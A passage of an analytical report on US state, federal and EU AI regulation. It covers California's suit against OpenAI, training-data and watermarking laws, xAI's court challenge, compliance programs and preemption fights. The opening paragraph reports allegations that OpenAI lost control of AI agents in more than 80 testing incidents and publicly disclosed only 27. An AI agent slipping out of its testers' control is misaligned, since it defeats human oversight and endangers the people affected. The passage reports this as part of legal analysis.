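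Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and misled the public about its precautions. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

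The older laws suit these facts better. The Unfair Competition Law covers misleading business practices in general, so Bonta doesn't have to prove a catastrophic risk or wait for an injury. It also prohibits "unlawful" practices, so the state could rely on a breach of another statute, such as SB 53. The drawback is that the penalties are smaller. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so one defendant would have to commit 400 violations to match a single maximum penalty under SB 53. He is also seeking court orders, restitution and any profits from the alleged violations, which could matter more to a company of OpenAI's size.

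Bonta doesn't appear to have sought any penalty under SB 53 itself so far. The alert's advice to prepare for SB 53 was good, but a developer that did no more than comply with it could still face a suit like this one.

### Marking AI-generated media and describing training data

SB 942 and AB 2013 apply well beyond frontier developers. Yavorsky's 2025 JD Supra listing includes no alert on either law, so the closest thing to commentary is Orrick's tracker, whose summaries of both laws are the firm's text. The table combines those summaries with details on AB 2013 from an online newsletter article, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

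| Start date | Who must act | Duty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2026 | Developers of generative AI (AB 2013) | Publish a summary of training data | None in the act; probably the Unfair Competition Law |
| August 2, 2026 | Providers of certain generative AI systems (SB 942) | Embed a hidden mark in AI-generated images, audio and video; offer a tool that detects the provider's own content | Up to $5,000 per violation |
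| January 1, 2027 | Certain large online platforms (SB 942) | Detect standard data about a file's origin and let users inspect it | Up to $5,000 per violation |
| January 1, 2028 | Makers of cameras and phones (SB 942) | Embed a hidden mark by default and offer users a further disclosure | Up to $5,000 per violation |

Under SB 942, when someone generates a video, the provider's system must embed a machine-readable mark in the file. If the user posts the video on a large platform, the platform has to find the mark and show viewers where the video came from. Until the platform duties begin in January 2027, a suspicious viewer has to guess which company's system made the video and try that company's detection tool. In Orrick's summary, the marking duty doesn't cover text, such as an essay written by a chatbot.

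A 2025 amendment, AB 853, postponed the start date and added the duties for platforms and device makers. Orrick also lists two 2026 amendments, SB 1000 and AB 2713, but doesn't say what they changed. The original act required providers to offer users a visible label as well as a hidden one, but Orrick's October entry mentions only the hidden one. A provider can't tell from the entry whether the legislature repealed the visible label requirement or Orrick left it out.

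AB 2013 requires a developer to publish a training-data summary covering 12 topics, including the sources or owners of its datasets, their size, when it collected the data, and whether they contain copyrighted material, personal information or purchased data. The duty covers systems released since January 1, 2022, even free ones. Popular AI notes that the act has no size threshold and no general exemption for models that anyone can download. The act also treats fine-tuning as a substantial update if it materially changes how a system works. The startup in the earlier example would probably have to publish a summary however few operations it used. Orrick's entry is a fair outline of the summary's contents, but it omits the 2022 date and doesn't explain that the act covers small companies.

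### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

xAI, which also sued over Colorado's AI act, is asking the federal courts to stop California from enforcing AB 2013 against it. The company argues that the law unconstitutionally compels it to speak about how it builds its Grok models, that the law is too vague, and that forced disclosure of trade secrets amounts to taking its property. Even a partial account of its sources, it says, could show rivals what data to collect.

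California replies that the summaries are factual product information that helps people compare systems and identify possible sources of bias or limitations. It also says that xAI hasn't identified a specific trade secret it would have to reveal. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University supports the state and argues in a brief, described on its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) page, that transparency laws can break large technology companies' control over information about their own systems.

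Much depends on how strictly the courts review the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which would require California to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. District Judge Jesus Bernal instead treated the summaries as likely commercial speech, which gets less protection, and denied a preliminary injunction on March 4, 2026. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on November 18. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court hadn't ruled by November 28.

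The summaries already online create a problem for both xAI and California. Popular AI reports that OpenAI's summary covers its systems together and divides the data into broad groups: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. If California accepts a summary this general, xAI can comply without revealing much, and its trade secret argument looks weak. But a summary that would fit almost any large language model doesn't help anyone compare models, which weakens the state's case for requiring it. If California demands more detail to make the summaries useful, xAI's objections become stronger.

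The law remains in force during the appeal. Because xAI asked for an injunction covering only itself, a win at this stage wouldn't excuse other developers from publishing their summaries.

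## Advice to companies under state, federal and EU rules

Yavorsky advises companies to build one AI governance program around principles that many laws share, then add whatever each jurisdiction requires. A company that rebuilt its procedures for every new statute would waste much of the work, because states may revise these laws soon after passing them. Colorado replaced its AI act before the original took effect, and California amended its AI Transparency Act in each of the two years after passing it.

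### One program with local additions

In the July 2025 episode of Orrick's RegFi podcast, *Inside the EU AI Act*, Yavorsky recommended that companies start from four documents: the OECD's AI principles, the EU AI Act, the Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, and ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A company would build its program on what these have in common, then add "jurisdiction-specific overlays". Which overlays it adds depends on its tolerance for risk and whether its industry is regulated. A company operating in both Europe and the US might follow the EU act in Europe and a lower standard in the US, where the law may not demand as much.

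Banks show why overlays matter. Jerry Buckley, one of the hosts, pointed out that most state privacy laws exempt institutions covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law, but that new AI laws may not. Yavorsky agreed and added that some states were narrowing the privacy exemption to cover only certain financial data rather than the whole institution. State privacy law might therefore apply to a bank's data about its website visitors, even if the bank had ignored that law for years.

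At a September 2024 event summarized in Orrick's *The Future of AI Regulation and Legislation*, Yavorsky named transparency, accountability, safety, ethics and human rights as broad principles shared by AI laws worldwide. Orrick's one-minute video from the same month, *How can founders navigate the explosion of state AI regulations?* (2024), sorts state laws into explainability, labeling and safety. Orrick's page doesn't name the speaker, so the advice is best credited to the firm. The three groups have no obvious place for discrimination, which was the main subject of Colorado's 2024 act and is the subject of Illinois's law on AI in employment. A founder who sells hiring software and relies on the video alone could miss the most important rules.

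### Six steps for a company

Together, these sources cover six steps, though none gives a complete procedure. On the podcast, Yavorsky put the inventory first because many companies don't know how their own staff use AI. The Colorado alert she wrote with three colleagues recommends four measures, which make up most of the middle steps.

| Step | What the company does | Source of the advice |
|---|---|---|
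| 1. Inventory | Asks people across the business which AI systems they use | Yavorsky, on Orrick's podcast |
| 2. Use policy | Lists allowed and prohibited uses and sets up an approval process | Article on the Gen AI Policy Builder, co-written by Yavorsky |
| 3. Risk review | Adopts a framework for managing AI risks and assesses other companies' AI before using it | Orrick's Colorado alert, co-written by Yavorsky |
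| 4. Vendor contracts | Adds AI risks to its contracting and vendor management procedures | The Colorado alert |
| 5. Records | Documents how it developed its own AI, how people should use it, and how it reduced the risks | The Colorado alert |
| 6. Incident response | Prepares for failures and data breaches | Orrick's biography of Yavorsky, without details |

Two examples in Orrick's *Legal Considerations for AI Adoption* (2025) show what can go wrong when companies skip the second and fourth steps. The page introduces a post that Yavorsky wrote for The L Suite, a community for in-house lawyers, based on a webinar with Laura Belmont, general counsel of Civis Analytics. In one example, a company uses AI to write product code that copyright can't protect, so competitors could be free to copy it. In the other, staff put confidential information through a language model without an enterprise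 license. Such licenses often restrict what the vendor may do with customers' data, and consumer accounts may lack those restrictions. An earlier unsigned article, Orrick's *8 Intellectual Property and Commercial Questions to Ask Your Generative AI Tool* (2023), warns that companies still face legal risk when they are only the "user" of a tool.

Incident response is the most urgent step but has the least public guidance. If an employee pastes a client's medical records into a chatbot, the company must quickly find out whether the vendor kept them, whom its contracts require it to notify, and whether a breach notification law applies. A company that has finished its inventory and collected its vendor contracts can answer these questions much faster.

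### The Gen AI Policy Builder

Orrick offers an online tool, the Gen AI Policy Builder, for drafting the use policy. Annette Hurst, Yavorsky and Daniel Healow described it in Orrick's *Generative AI Growth Demands New and Updated Company Policies* (2024). A company answers "a few questions" and receives a draft policy for its employees. Orrick calls the draft "human-authored", which suggests that lawyers wrote the clauses in advance and the answers determine which ones appear. The article doesn't list the questions or explain how the tool selects the text.

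The tool's draft sets out permitted and prohibited uses based on how the company plans to use AI and how much risk it accepts. It also includes rules for trade secrets and personal data, and an approval process so that employees don't adopt free tools without anyone knowing. Riskier uses get stricter checks. For example, an internal training document needs little review, but text that the company will publish needs more because it may contain facts the model made up.

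Orrick still promotes a version for young companies. Its *GenAI Policy Builder for Startups* says a policy is "essential for every startup" because customers, investors and employees value one.

A short questionnaire can't collect everything relevant to a company's AI policy. *Building a Context-Aware AI Policy* (2026), from another law firm, KJK, argues that the right policy depends on the commitments a company has already made and the types of information it handles, and that a template accounts for neither. Orrick's questions may cover the types of information, but probably not the commitments. If a software company has promised a hospital that no subcontractor will see patient data, a standard clause allowing "approved AI tools" could lead its staff to break that contract. The draft is useful for starting the discussion, but someone still has to compare it with the company's contracts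 and privacy notices.

### The 2025 proposal to pause state enforcement

Much of this work would have been less urgent if Congress had stopped states from enforcing their AI laws. Orrick's *What Happened to the Big Beautiful Bill’s AI Regulation Enforcement Pause?* (2025) explains an attempt to do so in that year's budget bill. JD Supra lists the alert among Yavorsky's articles, along with an earlier version written while the pause was still in the bill. The text refers to several authors, so its views aren't Yavorsky's alone.

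The pause would have covered state and local laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It was first set at ten years, and senators later cut it to five. The alert's list of laws at risk included California's AI Transparency Act, Colorado's AI act, Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act, and rules for real estate, insurance and health care.

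States could still have enforced federal law, laws that promote the use of AI, and general laws that affect AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". The last exception would have led to years of litigation. A state suing over a deceptive chatbot under its ordinary consumer protection law would first have had to show that the burden on AI companies wasn't disproportionate. The text quoted in the alert doesn't define "disproportionate".

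The Senate Commerce Committee tied the pause to federal broadband money, so states that enforced AI laws would have lost access to $500 million for AI infrastructure. Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, warned that the wording could put the whole $42.45 billion broadband program at risk. The alert reported her warning without saying whether she was right. The difference matters because few states would have risked their share of the larger sum, even if a state like California might have given up its share of the $500 million to keep its laws. The alert also overstated the effect of a funding condition when it said the pause would have "required" states to stop enforcing their laws.

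The Senate removed the pause on July 1, 2025, by 99 votes to 1. The alert said that Congress could try again in a separate bill or as part of another package. Later that year legislators considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill but left it out, according to McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026). The president also acted without Congress, which the alert had not predicted.

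### Preemption by executive action

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order doesn't itself invalidate any state law, as Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026) explains. It instructs federal agencies to put pressure on the states in several ways:

- The Justice Department had to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, which it did on January 9, 2026.
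- The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws, and states with such laws would lose some broadband funds.
- Other agencies had to consider attaching similar conditions to their own grants.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had to explain when federal law overrides state rules on AI output.

Gibson Dunn's *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* summarizes the argument for preemption, which is that differing state laws raise compliance costs and slow American developers in a global race. Those costs are real, especially for small companies. Buckley said on the podcast that if standards multiply and vary enough, only the largest companies will be able to comply. But the 2025 pause would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones, so it would have lowered costs mainly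 by leaving people with less protection.

Opponents also dispute the president's power to do this. Alan Butler, who heads EPIC, wrote that a president can't "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Orrick's January 2026 update, published in the firm's name, reported that 24 state attorneys general from both parties had opposed possible preemption by the Federal Communications Commission. The attorneys general cited the Tenth Amendment, which reserves powers to the states, and their own role in handling consumer complaints. As of March 2026, JD Supra's listing for Yavorsky had no separate article on the executive order.

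The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), published on July 1, says that a company could be deceiving consumers if it steers an AI system's output in ways they wouldn't reasonably expect, even if it does so to obey a state law. In its press release, the FTC (2026) gave Colorado's act as an example and called such a law "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

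This argument has two weaknesses. First, Colorado had already repealed the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*), and it's hard to see how the replacement act's notices to applicants would make a ranking less accurate. Second, even under the proposal, a company may avoid deception by being truthful about what its model aims to do. If so, a company can obey both the state and the FTC, which removes most of the conflict.

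EPIC told the FTC that it had no authority to preempt state law. Cato Institute's *Public Comment re Federal Trade Commission Request* agrees with the agency that state AI laws raise free speech problems, but also urges it to be restrained about its own powers. On November 29, Broadband Breakfast still described the FTC's statement as proposed, and no court had ruled on the FTC's theory or on the Justice Department's case against Colorado. Companies should therefore keep treating state laws as binding unless a court has blocked them.

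### Preemption in Congress

Only Congress could settle the matter quickly, and its proposals have become narrower. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which combined federal rules for frontier models with three years of preemption (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner that it replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling" (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but judged that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

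The same two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, protections for minors and rules for deployers. On November 19, Trahan proposed letting states keep any law more protective than the federal one, an approach known as "floor preemption".

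The bill would change little for most companies. An employer that screens applicants with AI is a deployer, so Colorado's rules would still apply to it. A frontier developer might not gain much either, because it would still have to meet New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents if that deadline counted as more protective than the federal rule. Someone would also have to decide which state laws are "more protective", which would be difficult for a law with a shorter deadline but a narrower definition of an incident.

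The House had not passed the bill by late November. If the bill doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in early January, it will have to be reintroduced in the next Congress, when Democrats will control the House.

### When the EU AI Act reaches an American company

The EU AI Act can apply to a company with no office in Europe. It covers developers anywhere that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, and deployers located in the EU. It also covers developers and deployers outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output. The act therefore probably covers a Texas firm that uses AI to rank candidates for an employer in Dublin, even if the software runs only in Texas.

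On the podcast, Yavorsky left most of the explanation of the act's details to Julia Apostle, an Orrick partner in Paris. Apostle said the vast majority of AI systems carry very few obligations. Many companies that classify their systems will find they only need to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Apostle also saw a benefit for American companies that build products on someone else's model, because the model's developer now has to give them technical information about it.

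The duties of general-purpose model developers began on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2, 2026. The rules for high-risk systems, including hiring software, were originally due to take effect that same day in 2026. On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them until no later than December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. JD Supra credits Yavorsky with an update on the proposal two weeks later. The EU revised the timetable in 2026, and Paul, Weiss' *The EU AI Act Risk Tiers and Shifting Gears* discusses the change.

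In July 2025, Apostle predicted that the EU would simplify the act but probably not pause it. She was right about the duties that began the next month, but the high-risk rules were delayed. A company that rushed to meet the original date spent money earlier than it had to, though it will still need most of that work.

### Where one program works and where it fails

The common-program advice works best where laws require the same action. The table gives four examples, and the last one concerns only frontier developers.

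| Subject | What one program can cover | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | A notice that the user is talking to AI | California's extra duties for companion chatbots, such as a suicide protocol |
| AI-generated media | A hidden, machine-readable mark on images, audio and video | The EU's marking rule also covers text |
| Hiring software | An inventory, a risk review and trained human reviewers | Which systems count, what notices must contain, and who can appeal |
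| Safety incidents | One internal process for detecting and investigating them | 72 hours to report in New York, 15 days in California |

Different deadlines are the easiest problem, since a company can adopt the shortest one everywhere, but different definitions are harder. Suppose the employer from the earlier example, which hires in Denver and Los Angeles, opens an office in Dublin. If a trained recruiter reads every application, the employer's ranking software can fall outside California's rules, but not necessarily outside Colorado's. Because the software profiles individual applicants, the EU act treats it as high-risk whatever the recruiter does. The company could follow the strictest rule in all three places, but it would then offer explanations and reviews to thousands of people who have no legal right to them. Yavorsky's overlays avoid that expense, but they require the company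 to keep three sets of instructions for one piece of software.

The shared standards may also not be accepted everywhere. Yavorsky recommended ISO 42001 as part of the foundation, but in the same episode Apostle said that the EU's AI Office had found an ISO standard on quality management inadequate for the act. She didn't name the standard, though ISO 42001 seems the most likely candidate. Apostle expected other countries to copy the EU's general approach but write different technical standards, because the EU's are meant to reflect European values and rights. An ISO certificate may help a company organize its work, but it may not satisfy a European regulator.

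The advice also has to hold up when a law is repealed. Yavorsky said on the podcast that Colorado's 2024 act resembled the EU act in how it divided duties between developers and deployers. At the time, that was a good reason to prepare for both together. Ten months later, Colorado dropped the requirements for risk programs and impact assessments that had made the two laws similar. A company that had written detailed procedures for the 2024 act would have had to discard or rewrite many of them. One that had followed only the alert's four general measures would have lost much less work, because Colorado still requires documentation from developers and California requires a risk assessment. But it wouldn't have learned from those measures what to write in a Colorado rejection notice, or that it had 30 days to send one.
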